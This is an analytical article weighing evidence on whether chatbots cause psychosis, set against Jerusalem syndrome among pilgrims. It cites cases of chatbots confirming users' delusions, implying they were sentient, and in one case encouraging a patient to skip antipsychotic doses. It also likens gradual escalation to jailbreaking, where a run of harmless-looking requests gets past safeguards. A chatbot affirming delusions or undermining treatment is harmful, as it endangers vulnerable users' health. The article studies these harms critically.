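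Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit. Nineteen of these people already had a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder. Another 19 had a different risk factor, such as drug use, post-traumatic stress disorder or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen had no known risk factor but had only become eccentric, for instance by taking up a strange theory in mathematics, and otherwise lived normally. The remaining six had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic. They make up 10% of the 60, or 14% without the eccentrics. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere between about 5% and 20%.

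The readers who reported Alexander's six cases mentioned no risk factors, but they may not have known much about their friends' health. The man Shah and Morrin describe shows how easily such a report could mislead. He had no previous psychiatric illness and no known family history of it, and he had used chatbots in ordinary ways at home and at work for several years. A friend could honestly have reported that he was fine until he started talking to ChatGPT about his spiritual awakening. But a week before he went to hospital, he had taken about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he then slept about five hours in six nights. His doctors think the drugs were the more likely cause. Like the woman who searched for her dead brother in ChatGPT, he was predisposed despite having no history of psychosis.

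For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed people who had not come to anyone's attention. In July 2025 they paid Americans aged 18 to 25 to fill in an online questionnaire. Of the 846 who had used AI chatbots or similar tools, 241 had an elevated risk of psychosis according to a standard screening test, and the other 605 scored lower. The two groups were about equally likely to have tried AI. But 22% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 10% of the others, and 46% considered it a therapist, compared with 22% of the others.

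The survey also asked about beliefs that resemble delusions. For example, 24% of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI helped them understand secret messages meant only for them, compared with 7% of the low-risk group. As at the Hajj, the low-risk group was so much larger that it still accounted for 42 of the 100 people who agreed. Some of them may have agreed carelessly or with something milder in mind, such as a personalised advertisement.

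The result does not show that 58% of these young people were predisposed. The screening test asks about unusual thoughts and perceptions, so a previously healthy person who came to believe in secret messages through a chatbot might score high for that reason. Buck and Maheux questioned everyone only once and acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the risk or the chatbot use came first.

Each way of finding cases leaves out certain people:

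| Sample | Well beforehand | Whom it probably misses |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Noor hospital, 92 patients | 52% in a first episode, of any disorder | Pilgrims whose companions coped without a doctor |
| Özen, 294 patients | 40% never treated before | Those pilgrims, and people whose families kept them at home in Turkey |
| Alqahtani and colleagues, 173 people with psychotic-like experiences | About 90% reported no psychiatric history | Pilgrims too ill or too suspicious for an interview |
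| Danish records, 38 patients | Unknown | Users who never saw a psychiatrist |
| Press reports, 36 cases | Unknown | People with a known illness and an undramatic relapse |
| Astral Codex Ten, 60 cases | 10% became fully psychotic with no known risk factor | People who hid their beliefs from friends |

### How many cases coincidence would produce

NIMH's wide range for the ordinary rate of psychosis implies that 6 to 38 visitors to Jerusalem would become psychotic by coincidence each year. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) gives a more precise rate, which narrows this estimate. It pooled studies from many countries, excluding psychoses with a physical cause, and found about 27 new cases per 100,000 person-years. A person-year is one person for a year, or 52 people for a week each.

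If two million visitors a year each stayed a week, they would spend about 38,500 person-years in the country (two million divided by 52). At a rate of 27 per 100,000 person-years, about 10 visitors a year would have a first psychotic episode during their stay, compared with Bar-El's roughly three type III cases a year.

The comparison is a little unfair to Bar-El, because nearly all his type III patients were devout Protestants, while the 10 first episodes a year expected by coincidence include every kind of visitor and every kind of psychosis. Nobody has published the share of visitors who were devout Protestants. If it was one in ten, coincidence would produce about one first episode a year in that group, leaving two of the three cases a year unexplained. If it was nearer one in three, coincidence could produce all three, provided that first episodes in such people usually took this form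 in Jerusalem.

It is fairer to compare the 10 with all the tourists at Kfar Shaul who had no psychiatric history, whatever form their illness took. If the four-to-one ratio held throughout, there were seven to ten of them a year, depending on which hospital total one uses, which is close to what coincidence predicts. The match is partly luck, since an average stay of two weeks would double the prediction. Some of those who fell ill also probably got home before anyone treated them. But these figures show little sign of a large group of healthy people whom Jerusalem made psychotic.

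Many of the patients who were already ill might have relapsed at the same time had they stayed at home. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300. If it were as common among the two million visitors, about 6,700 of them would have it, and if a quarter of those relapsed each year, about 32 would do so during a week's visit. Kfar Shaul admitted roughly 30 to 40 tourists with a psychiatric history each year. People with schizophrenia probably travel less than others, which would lower the estimate of 32, but some travel to Jerusalem because of their illness, which would raise it.

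The same rate gives a closer estimate for ChatGPT, which had about 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026. About 320,000 of them would have a first psychotic episode within a year, or some 6,000 every week, even if the chatbot had no effect. This assumes that they all use it throughout the year and that their risk is the same as in the studies Jongsma and colleagues pooled. The real figure could well be higher, since many users are young adults, and first episodes usually occur at that age.

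Most of those 320,000 would have used ChatGPT for recipes and emails, and nobody would connect it with their illness. But if one in a hundred happened to be talking to it for hours a day when the illness began, more than 3,000 cases a year would wrongly look like harm from a chatbot. Researchers have so far described several hundred cases, so the number of cases alone can't show that chatbots cause psychosis.

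Alexander's survey has the same problem. He estimated that about one person in 100,000 a year becomes fully psychotic through a chatbot without any earlier risk factor. That is less than 4% of the ordinary rate of first episodes of psychosis. If one in every 27 people with a new psychosis happened to be a heavy chatbot user with no known risk factor, coincidence alone would account for his estimate.

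The users with real symptoms in OpenAI's figures could all have been ill before they ever used a chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% a week. If that rate still held, 840,000 of 1.2 billion users would show such signs each week, about 140 times the 6,000 first episodes one would expect by coincidence. But the 840,000 would include people who had been ill for years, and about four million of the 1.2 billion should have schizophrenia alone.

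Many of the 840,000 might not be ill at all. OpenAI warns that even an accurate test for something rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 20 of 100,000 users have such symptoms, and the software finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 50 of the other 99,980. It has flagged 68 people, about 0.07% of the users, and nearly three-quarters of them are well. These error rates are invented, but they are plausible for a program that has to distinguish a manic user from a novelist or an enthusiastic physics student. The estimate is useful for planning how ChatGPT should reply, but we can learn almost nothing from it about who was healthy beforehand.

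### Studies that could settle it

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that current reports cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard wants three kinds of further research, one of which is case reports from doctors. Case reports will help to show what happens in the conversations, but even a large number of them will not show what share of sufferers were well beforehand, because doctors choose which patients to write about.

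A better way to measure the split would be to study every patient who comes to a group of clinics with a first psychotic episode, whether or not they mention a chatbot. Interviewers who did not know how much each patient had used chatbots would ask the patient and a relative about earlier symptoms, family illness and drug use. Other researchers would read the chat logs, since patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. On the stress-vulnerability model, a person needs less vulnerability to become psychotic if a chatbot helps to cause the psychosis. If chatbots contribute, heavy users should therefore have fewer ill relatives and fewer early symptoms than the other patients. If they have as many or more, it is more likely that they were becoming ill anyway and spent that time with a chatbot.

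This would still leave out everyone who used a chatbot heavily and stayed well. To learn how often chatbots harm healthy people, researchers would have to start with healthy people and follow them. If they followed 100,000 heavy users and 100,000 light users for a year, they would expect about 27 first episodes in each group even if heavy use had no effect. If heavy use doubled the risk, the difference between 54 and 27 would be easy to detect. If it added only one case per 100,000, they would need more than 20 million people in each group to distinguish the increase from chance. But the harm probably falls mostly on the heaviest users. If Alexander's one case per 100,000 came entirely from the top 2% of users, the rate among them would be about 77 per 100,000 instead of 27, and a study of 100,000 such people would easily detect the increase.

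The researchers would have to measure chatbot use perhaps six months before the first symptoms, because heavy use in the last few weeks before them may be part of the illness. Even then, heavy users might differ from light users in ways nobody had recorded, such as loneliness. Companies could solve this problem, because they often release a new version of a chatbot to a random share of users first. If fewer people became psychotic with a less sycophantic version than with the old one, earlier illness could not explain the difference, because users were assigned to the versions at random.

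Some countries, including Pakistan, have allotted places on the Hajj by lottery. The losers are a good comparison group because they are as devout and as keen to go as the winners. Researchers could compare how many winners and losers became psychotic during the pilgrimage. Of 100,000 winners away for six weeks, only about three would have a first episode by coincidence, so researchers would need to combine many years of lotteries to detect an effect unless it was very large.

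## How the episodes begin and what else is present at onset

It is hard to establish years later whether someone was well before an episode, but the first days are often better documented. Relatives and tour guides may see a pilgrim fall ill, and a chatbot user's messages are usually preserved in order. This evidence shows how quickly the episodes develop and what else was happening, such as a night flight or a death in the family, that might have set off a psychosis even without the pilgrimage or the chatbot.

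### From agitation to the sermon

The seven stages of type III come in a fixed order: agitation, a wish to leave the group, compulsive washing and nail-cutting, making a white gown (often out of hotel sheets), shouting or singing, a procession to a holy place, and a sermon there. Bar-El's team identified two points at which other people should step in. When a tourist asks to go off alone, a guide who knows about the syndrome can refer them to Kfar Shaul. If nobody does, the team wrote, the later stages are usually unavoidable. The shouting or singing should alert hotel staff as well as guides, because the team expected the procession and sermon to follow unless they got the visitor professional help.

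The team offered no data for these claims. To support them, they would need to know what happened to tourists who reached the second stage but were never referred, including any who recovered on their own. Their criteria exclude people who recovered early, since a visitor had to go through all seven stages to count as type III. The 42 cases would therefore not include someone who washed obsessively for two days and then calmed down without help or, strictly speaking, anyone whom a guide stopped in time.

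Wanting to leave the group is also very common among healthy tourists. If one in 1,000 of the two million annual tourists seemed nervous and asked to go off alone, that would be 2,000 people a year, of whom about three would have the pure syndrome. A guide who sent them all to a psychiatrist would nearly always be wrong, although a few of the tourists might have some other illness. The white gown is a much better sign, but it appears only after the visitor has become ill.

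The seven stages describe only type III. In type I the illness begins before the journey, sometimes very shortly before. One South African with bipolar disorder came to Jerusalem four times, each time after being hospitalised for a manic episode. He said he had come to kill a man who had raped his daughter, but when he was well he recognised this idea as part of his illness. His family always warned the Israeli health authorities, and doctors admitted him as soon as he arrived. Jerusalem cannot have precipitated these episodes, because he was already manic when he landed.

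### The slower course with chatbots

The best-known account of how chatbot-associated delusions begin comes from Hamilton Morrin and his team, who examined 17 cases that news articles described in detail between April and June 2025. Sapatkin (2025), in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*, summarises the path they found. People come to trust the chatbot through everyday use, then ask it personal or philosophical questions. Its agreement strengthens their unusual beliefs and leads them to use it more, until they are fixated and may find it hard to get out of the cycle.

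Olisaeloka and colleagues retell the case of an Ontario man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis who began by using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment. During a three-week episode, he became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He grew anxious and paranoid, slept badly and lost his appetite. The Danish student's delusions also began after he had used ChatGPT for ordinary tasks, and he reached hospital after about eight weeks.

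Morrin's team suggest that a gradual course may also get past a chatbot's safeguards. They compare it with jailbreaking, in which someone gets forbidden material from a chatbot through a series of requests that each look harmless. If a man announces in his first message that he is the Messiah, the chatbot may well suggest that he see a doctor. It may be less likely to do so if he has built up to the claim over three weeks.

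The path from practical chatbot use to delusion is less informative than it looks. Morrin's team found it only in "some of these cases", as quoted in Landymore's *New Paper Finds Cases of "AI Psychosis" Manifesting Differently From Schizophrenia*, and could not determine which of the 17 people had earlier risk factors. Nearly everybody starts with practical questions, and many healthy people go on to personal ones. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 24% of American adults had used chatbots for their mental health and 16% for companionship. Like wanting to walk around Jerusalem alone, confiding in a chatbot is therefore a poor warning sign.

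Interviews with former users give a similar picture without relying on journalists. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who believed they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical or creative work, but "eventually that turned into some emotional venting", one said. Often they then developed a technical project or a grand theory with the chatbot, which praised it strongly. Several came to believe the chatbot was alive. Some publicised the work, contacted outsiders or tried to obtain patents. Some lost sleep or money, or damaged their relationships.

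The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), adds that participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including their families. It also describes a messianic view of oneself. One participant recalled that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and that this had left them with a job to do, which is fairly similar to what pilgrims preach in Jerusalem. But the researchers recruited all nine participants from an online community for people who have had these experiences. Members who hear many accounts that begin with homework and end in revelation may come to remember their own experiences in the same order.

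Chat logs avoid this problem because users wrote them at the time. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues studied contain 4,761 conversations, and some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest than otherwise, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient.

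These results could mean that talk of love keeps people in the conversation, or that people raise the subject when they already intend to keep talking. Either way, the results concern how long a conversation lasts, not how an illness starts. Because all 19 users had delusions, we cannot tell from the logs how often lonely or infatuated users stay well.

### Days in Jerusalem, weeks or months with a chatbot

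A type III visitor typically recovers about a week after the first agitation. Episodes with chatbots usually last longer. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis "over days or weeks", without a single tipping point. Among the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the median length of chatbot use was 12 months and the median length of symptoms was four months, although fewer than half of the reports included either figure. Neither figure measures how long users took to become ill, since they may have used the chatbot for ordinary tasks for months beforehand.

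The length of a holiday explains some of the difference. Most tourists spend a week or two in Israel, so Bar-El's team in Jerusalem could only see reactions that developed quickly. A reaction that took two months to develop would begin after the tourist got home. The pilgrims' episodes may also have started before they arrived. If a childhood with the Bible or months of looking forward to the trip prepared a visitor for the breakdown, counting from the day of arrival leaves out that preparation, just as counting from the last evening before hospital would leave out a chatbot user's earlier conversations.

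Some chatbot users also become ill very quickly. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* reports that in the 36 cases from the media, bad outcomes followed anything from less than 48 hours to months of use. The American medical professional who looked for her dead brother in ChatGPT was admitted to hospital a few hours after a sleepless night using it. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists an autistic man of 30, with no earlier psychiatric incidents, who developed grandiose delusions and went to hospital repeatedly. He was severely short of sleep and had exchanged more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes.

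Both of these people had hardly slept, whereas the Danish student, whose illness developed slowly, usually slept eight hours a night. Three cases prove very little, but they raise the possibility that how quickly an episode develops depends more on lost sleep than on whether it arises in a city or in conversations with a chatbot.

### The jet-lag study

In *Time zone change and major psychiatric morbidity* (2002), Gregory Katz and several colleagues examined one cause of lost sleep, travel across time zones. They studied 152 foreign travellers who were patients at Kfar Shaul between 1993 and 1998. On their way to Israel, 81 had crossed seven or more time zones, mostly flying east, and 71 had crossed three or fewer. The two groups did not differ significantly in background, religion, psychiatric history or diagnosis.

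The researchers linked an episode to jet lag only if it began within seven days of landing and the patient had either been free of major mental problems before the flight or been in good remission for at least a year. Such relapses were more common among patients who had crossed seven or more time zones than among those who had crossed fewer (P = .04), but first episodes were about equally common in both groups (P = .5). If jet lag had no effect, the chance of finding a difference in relapses at least this large would be one in 25, which is fairly weak evidence. With two comparisons, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is nearly 8%.

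Counting the time zones patients crossed has an advantage over asking them how they slept. Insomnia may be a symptom of an illness that has already begun, but illness cannot change the number of time zones between a patient's home and Tel Aviv. Still, people who fly in from America may differ from people who fly in from Europe in ways the researchers did not measure. A long flight also makes it easy to miss a dose of medication. Missed doses could cause relapses in people with a known illness but not first episodes in healthy people, which is the pattern the study found.

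We can't conclude that jet lag is harmless to healthy travellers. If four in five of these patients had a psychiatric history, as in the 1991 study, only about 30 did not, and some of those probably fell ill more than a week after landing. Only an enormous effect would show up in so few people. The result for relapses, if it is real, supports Kalian and Witztum's view that most of these travellers are already ill when they arrive. But it also suggests that the flight can precipitate a relapse, whether or not the destination is holy.

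The patient described by Pierre and colleagues may have relapsed in a similar way. Three months after her first episode, she slept little because of air travel and again came to believe that she was in contact with her brother. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic, restarted her stimulant and resumed long conversations with ChatGPT. The new delusions arose largely without its encouragement, and she had found the newer model "much harder to manipulate". The lost sleep and the change in medication therefore seem to explain her relapse better than anything the chatbot wrote.

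### Sleep, stimulants, grief and isolation

A confounder often accompanies the setting and can also help cause the illness, so people may blame the setting for the confounder's effects. Sleep loss is one example, since travellers lose sleep wherever they go, and someone who uses a chatbot until dawn loses sleep regardless of what the chatbot writes.

Sleep loss is especially hard to interpret because it can both trigger mania and be an early symptom of it. The woman who believed she was the Virgin Mary had gone three or four nights without sleep, but that does not show whether the sleep loss or the illness came first. It helps to know whether something outside the illness kept the person awake. Pierre's patient had already lost sleep from being on call when she first opened ChatGPT, so the chatbot cannot have caused that loss. The case Shah and Morrin describe is harder to judge, because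 the mushrooms and other drugs, the mania, or the long conversations with ChatGPT could each have kept the man awake.

Sometimes the setting itself causes the lost sleep. An all-night vigil keeps pilgrims awake, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* suggests that a chatbot's constant availability can do the same to its users. In such cases, sleep loss is part of how the setting does harm rather than a competing explanation for the episode.

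Stimulants can cause psychosis directly, and they also keep people awake to use the chatbot for longer. Other drugs can also make it hard to tell what caused an episode. *Lost in Delusion* includes a 41-year-old man who became paranoid and grandiose after working with AI for long periods, sleeping very little and taking anabolic or hormone supplements. Steroids and cannabis had contributed to an earlier psychosis. The cases of the type III pilgrims should be easier to interpret, provided that Bar-El's team succeeded in excluding drug users.

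Grief may lead a person to a shrine or a chatbot, and it is also stressful. Pierre's patient had lost her brother three years before her episode. The man who took the mushrooms had lost a parent a few years earlier, and he was also under stress at work and in debt from gambling. A death that long ago is less likely to have triggered an episode than a sleepless night on call, although the brother's death clearly gave the woman's delusion its subject. Bar-El's team did not report whether any of their 42 visitors had recently lost a relative, so grief could have contributed to some of those episodes too.

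Isolation may come before an episode or result from it. Type I visitors mostly travel alone, whereas type III visitors arrive with others and then want to leave them, which makes their isolation an early symptom. With chatbot users, the order is often unclear. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer who had a first psychosis with paranoid delusions and insomnia after several stresses built up. She had always tended to withdraw and brood when a relationship was under strain, so a colleague might not have recognized withdrawal that month as a change.

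In the survey of 185 reports, 56.8% mentioned social isolation and 15.7% mentioned lost sleep. The gap does not mean that isolation matters more, because the form for relatives and friends included a question about whether the person had become isolated but none about sleep. The published figures imply that about 84% of the second-hand reports mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of the first-hand ones. The researchers also classified isolation as an outcome of the episode, so even the higher figure does not show that isolated people are more likely to become deluded.

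### Shared warning signs, and the few that anyone has tested

Several early signs appear in both groups, but researchers have hardly tested whether any of them predicts an episode.

| Sign | Pilgrims | Chatbot users | Tested as a predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Night flights, jet lag, nights without sleep | Prominent in several case reports | Only indirectly, through time zones; linked with relapses but not first episodes |
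| Agitation or elation | Stage 1 of type III | Common in the manic cases | No |
| Leaving or avoiding companions | Stage 2 of type III | In more than half of the 185 reports | No |
| A sense of mission | The sermon; often the reason for the trip in type I | In the interviews and many press cases | No |
| Rising use, or talk of love and sentience | Does not apply | In the chat logs and interviews | Only as predictors of longer conversations |

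Pierre and colleagues propose two red flags for chatbot users. The first is immersion, in which the person talks to the chatbot instead of to other people. The second is deification, in which the person treats the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence or a god. Both are sensible for a doctor to ask about, but the proposal is based on one patient, some press reports and the team's other clinical experience. Au Yeung and colleagues similarly describe growing chatbot use that displaces sleep, self-care, work and relationships, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated the pattern.

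To test a warning sign, researchers have to record it before anyone is ill and count the people who show it but stay well. In Jerusalem, guides could note every tourist who asks to leave the group and check on them a week later, but with about three type III cases a year, this would take a very long time. A warning sign should be easier to test among chatbot users, because there are so many of them and their messages already exist. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, reports that Karthik Sarma hopes the joint study by UCSF and Stanford will find markers in the logs that could predict a crisis. But that study looks at patients with mental illness, and a marker that appeared in most of their logs might be just as common among healthy users. Researchers would need healthy users' logs to find out.

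Even a large collection of logs may not be enough. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can type similar words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would still consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue, and then to find out how they slept that night. They also want doctors to report suspected cases as they occur and, with patients' consent, link the conversations to hospital records. Such records could show whether the sleeplessness or the strange ideas came first, which is usually impossible to establish from an interview months later.

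## Whether leaving the setting ends the episode

Bar-El's team reported that type III visitors usually returned to normal within five to seven days. Mild tranquillisers or melatonin were normally the only medication they needed. The staff mainly tried to get patients back to their tour group or in touch with family. They also gave short-term psychotherapy and sometimes brought in a priest. In the team's experience, improvement was "facilitated by, or dependent on" getting the patient away from Jerusalem and its holy places.

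Those are two different claims. If distance only helps recovery, a patient who stays in the city should recover more slowly, but if recovery depends on distance, that patient should stay ill. The team gave no figures to support either claim, such as how many of the 42 left Jerusalem or what happened to anyone who stayed. They also wrote that patients often recovered spontaneously. Kfar Shaul is in Jerusalem, so any patient who got better on its wards did so within a few kilometres of the Church of the Holy Sepulchre. Even the American who thought he was Samson, a type I visitor with schizophrenia, calmed down there on antipsychotic medication before his father took him home.

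The Swiss lawyer's case also leaves it unclear whether leaving the setting ends the episode. His illness lasted about as long as the tour's week in Israel, so he recovered at about the time the group was due to fly to Egypt. Bar-El's team wrote that the syndrome passed and that he then rejoined the tour. If that order is right, the patient they used as their model case recovered before he left.

Even if patients improved faster after leaving, distance from the setting might not be the reason. Someone who flies home also gets their own bed, their family and a doctor who speaks their language. *Death as attraction*, a travel-medicine review, says that returning home can be the best treatment for syndromes that emotionally charged places seem to trigger. But it also lists jet lag and alcohol among the possible causes of psychosis in travellers, and the effects of both would normally wear off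 within days wherever the traveller was.

Fast recovery is also partly built into the definition of type III, because Bar-El's team described these patients as people who recover fairly spontaneously and then seem to live normally. If a visitor with no psychiatric history had still been preaching two months later, the doctors would probably have diagnosed him with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he would not be among the 42.

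### Four replies from 42 patients

If Kalian and Witztum are right that these visitors have a chronic illness, many of the 42 should have fallen ill again at home. Even if the visitors were ordinary patients with a brief psychosis, the studies that Provenzani and colleagues pooled suggest that about ten would have had another episode within a year, and about eight would eventually have been diagnosed with schizophrenia or something close to it.

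The failed follow-up leaves this open. The four people who answered the hospital's letter all felt well, but people who are well are more likely to write and thank a hospital. Even without that bias, we could learn little from four replies. If ten of the 42 had relapsed and four of the 42 had replied at random, the chance that all four were well would be about one in three. Former patients reached by telephone also insisted that they were well and did not want to talk about Jerusalem, but the team did not report how many it reached. The Swiss lawyer, who was still healthy after six years, is the only type III patient with a reported long-term outcome.

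A person can also leave the setting and keep the belief. The German academic who fought with the priests went back to his university post, and three years later he was still spreading his version of Christianity. He regretted only that he could not do it in Jerusalem. He was never psychotic, so his case can't show whether psychosis clears, but it is a reason not to judge recovery by whether someone has stopped causing trouble.

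### What stopping and starting again can prove

When doctors suspect that a medicine is causing a rash, they stop the medicine and see whether the rash fades. If it fades, and then returns when the patient takes the medicine again, they have fairly good evidence that the medicine was responsible. Removing a person from a city or a chatbot and later re-exposing them can provide the same kind of evidence, provided that the illness would not have cleared by itself in that time and that nothing else important changed on the same days. Both conditions are hard to meet in psychosis, because brief episodes often clear without treatment and a family that takes away a phone will usually also call a doctor.

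Removing a person from the setting tests whether it perpetuates the episode, since an episode that the setting only triggered may continue after the person leaves. Re-exposure is a better test of whether the setting precipitates episodes, because the person is well at the start.

Coincidence would be an unlikely explanation if a recovered pilgrim went back to Jerusalem for two weeks and became psychotic again. If relapses were spread evenly over the first year after a brief psychosis, the chance of one in any particular two weeks would be about 1%. Another night flight might be a good explanation, though. Bar-El's team did not report any type III visitor who went back. The South African with bipolar disorder did return repeatedly, but he was already manic each time he arrived.

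Re-exposure to a chatbot is usually weaker evidence because it lasts longer. Over three months of renewed use, the chance of a coincidental relapse would be about 6% on the same assumptions, and higher in someone who had just stopped an antipsychotic.

### The woman who relapsed

Pierre and colleagues' patient who searched for her dead brother in ChatGPT comes closest to a full sequence of exposure, removal and re-exposure. She arrived at the hospital agitated, disorganised, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors tried three antipsychotics in turn and settled on a low dose of cariprazine, with a sedative at night when she needed it. They also stopped her stimulant and began withdrawing her antidepressant, venlafaxine. Her delusions cleared completely, and she went home after seven days.

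Pierre and colleagues do not report whether she used ChatGPT in hospital, but a week on a psychiatric ward presumably at least ended the all-night sessions. The stay also gave her a chance to sleep, and she was no longer taking the stimulant, so we cannot tell which of these changes helped.

She relapsed three months later, after a flight. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the cariprazine and restarted the stimulant and the venlafaxine. Venlafaxine can trigger mania in some people. She had also gone back to ChatGPT, which she named Alfred after Batman's butler. She asked it for therapy and talked to it at length about whether a man liked her. This time her delusions included the belief that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Back in hospital, she took cariprazine again and went home after three days without persistent delusions. She planned to use ChatGPT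 only for work.

Her relapse is not good evidence that the chatbot was responsible, because her medication and sleep had also changed. Pierre and colleagues also take ChatGPT's small part in the new delusions as a sign that its role may have been coincidental. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that it may be hard to tell in a single patient whether a chatbot triggered an episode or amplified one that was already starting. He recommends careful timelines, which matter here because the accounts differ. Live Science places her return to long chatbot sessions on a sleepless night, but the case report places the long conversations before the flight. If the case report is right, she used ChatGPT heavily for a while without becoming psychotic and fell ill only when she also lost sleep.

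### The Danish student in hospital

The Danish student agreed to enter a closed ward but became more agitated there. He walked into other patients' rooms in the middle of the night, wanted to leave, and threw water at a doctor. The doctors detained him under the Danish Mental Health Act and injected him with lorazepam, a sedative, against his will. Over the next few days he put up notes for the staff on the walls and slept about eight hours a night, and his symptoms seemed to fade. He left on the fifth day, although the staff urged him to stay. They judged that he was no longer psychotic but might still be mildly manic, and they prescribed a low dose of the antipsychotic olanzapine, which he later said he had never taken.

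The student kept writing to ChatGPT throughout his hospital stay, and it kept confirming his delusions. A pilgrim admitted to a hospital leaves the holy places, but the student could take the chatbot onto the ward. His doctors did not know that the chatbot mattered, since nobody had followed up on his remark about it on the day he arrived.

He therefore seemed to begin recovering while he was still fully exposed. But three months later he told the doctors that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to do and say to get out. Three weeks after he left, clinicians found no delusions, and he understood that he had been ill, so he may have recovered mostly at home in those three weeks. By the three-month check he had graduated and was applying for jobs, though he was emotionally fragile and doubted himself. At seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

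Whether removal helped him depends on when he stopped using ChatGPT, and the case report does not give a date. If he stopped when he got home, his recovery soon afterwards would fit the idea that the chatbot had kept him ill. But he may have lost interest in it as the mania faded, so that stopping was a result of recovery, or he may have continued to use it for ordinary tasks. His psychiatrist has read the whole log, so the dates of his last messages about "the Herd" could probably narrow this down.

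His recovery shows that a severe chatbot-associated delusion can clear without an antipsychotic. It does not prove that the chatbot caused the delusion, because mania also ends without treatment in many people, often after a few months. About 11 weeks passed between the trip on which his family first noticed a change and the check-up at which he was well.

### Three patients with restricted use

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whose treatment seemed to fail as long as his chatbot use went unnoticed. He had a history of social anxiety and believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. After six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone he was hardly better, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah.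 A support worker he had come to trust found out that Noah had agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

His doctors replaced the tablets with long-acting injections, eventually monthly ones. They also taught him how chatbots work, steered him towards a support group that met in person, and agreed with him to limit his chatbot use to short, supervised tasks. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and complained that the chatbot had misled him.

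This is good evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment, although Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that he may also have skipped doses because he did not think he was ill. It is weaker evidence that the conversations themselves kept the delusions going, because his improvement closely followed how reliably he had his injections. If Noah harmed him mainly by persuading him not to take his tablets, the injections might have been enough even if he had kept talking to it every evening.

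The 13-year-old girl Aquilina describes lost access more abruptly, when her parents confiscated her phone. They found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a boy or girl she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She sometimes talked to it for five hours a night and later called it "a replacement friend". She was lonely, other children had bullied her, and she had a history of anxiety and low mood and a family history of mood disorders. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus.

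Olanzapine, a short course of sedatives and intensive treatment at home cleared her mania within three weeks. About two months after she first came to hospital she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. The depression fits Kalian and Witztum's view of the pilgrims better than Bar-El's, since removing the phone did not end the illness. The chatbot could still have brought on her first manic episode earlier than it would otherwise have come.

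The man who had taken mushrooms and other drugs refused olanzapine in the emergency department, citing a chatbot's advice. Shah and Morrin report that his family then restricted his access to his laptop and that the ward wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He also accepted olanzapine, slept normally again and had therapy. After two weeks he was much better and could see that the chatbot had amplified his ideas.

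But when he entered a second hospital for a voluntary six-week stay, he was mildly manic and had little insight, although he had agreed to continue the restriction on ChatGPT at home. He then refused olanzapine again, so the chatbot can't have been his only reason for refusing it. He still improved over the next few weeks without the drug, and his psychosis did not return. By then he had also been off psychedelics for weeks, which may explain more of his recovery than the restriction does.

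| Patient | Earlier history | Treatment | Chatbot use after admission or diagnosis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, first episode | Depression, anxiety, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | Antipsychotics and a sedative; doctors stopped her stimulant | Not reported in hospital; resumed afterwards | No delusions after seven days |
| Same woman, three months later | The first episode | The same antipsychotic | Planned to use it only for work | Home after three days without persistent delusions |
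| Danish student, twenties | None known | Sedatives; never took his antipsychotic | Continued on the ward; no date for stopping | No delusions three weeks after leaving; well at seven months |
| Man, 19 | Social anxiety | Antipsychotic tablets, then injections; education and group support | Heavy at first, then limited and supervised | Weaker delusions after about three months |
| Girl, 13 | Anxiety and low mood; mood disorder in the family | Antipsychotic and sedatives | Parents confiscated her phone | Mania gone in three weeks; later depression and a bipolar diagnosis |
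| Man, thirties | No diagnosis; occasional drug use | Antipsychotic for part of the time, sleep medication, therapy | Ban on the ward, then agreed restriction | Psychosis gone within weeks; mild mania lasted longer |

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Complete removal from the setting does not look necessary. The 19-year-old improved while still allowed some chatbot use, and the American "Samson" improved while still in Jerusalem. It is less clear whether anyone recovers while continuing the same intense conversations. The Danish student is the most likely example, but he may have stopped before he recovered.

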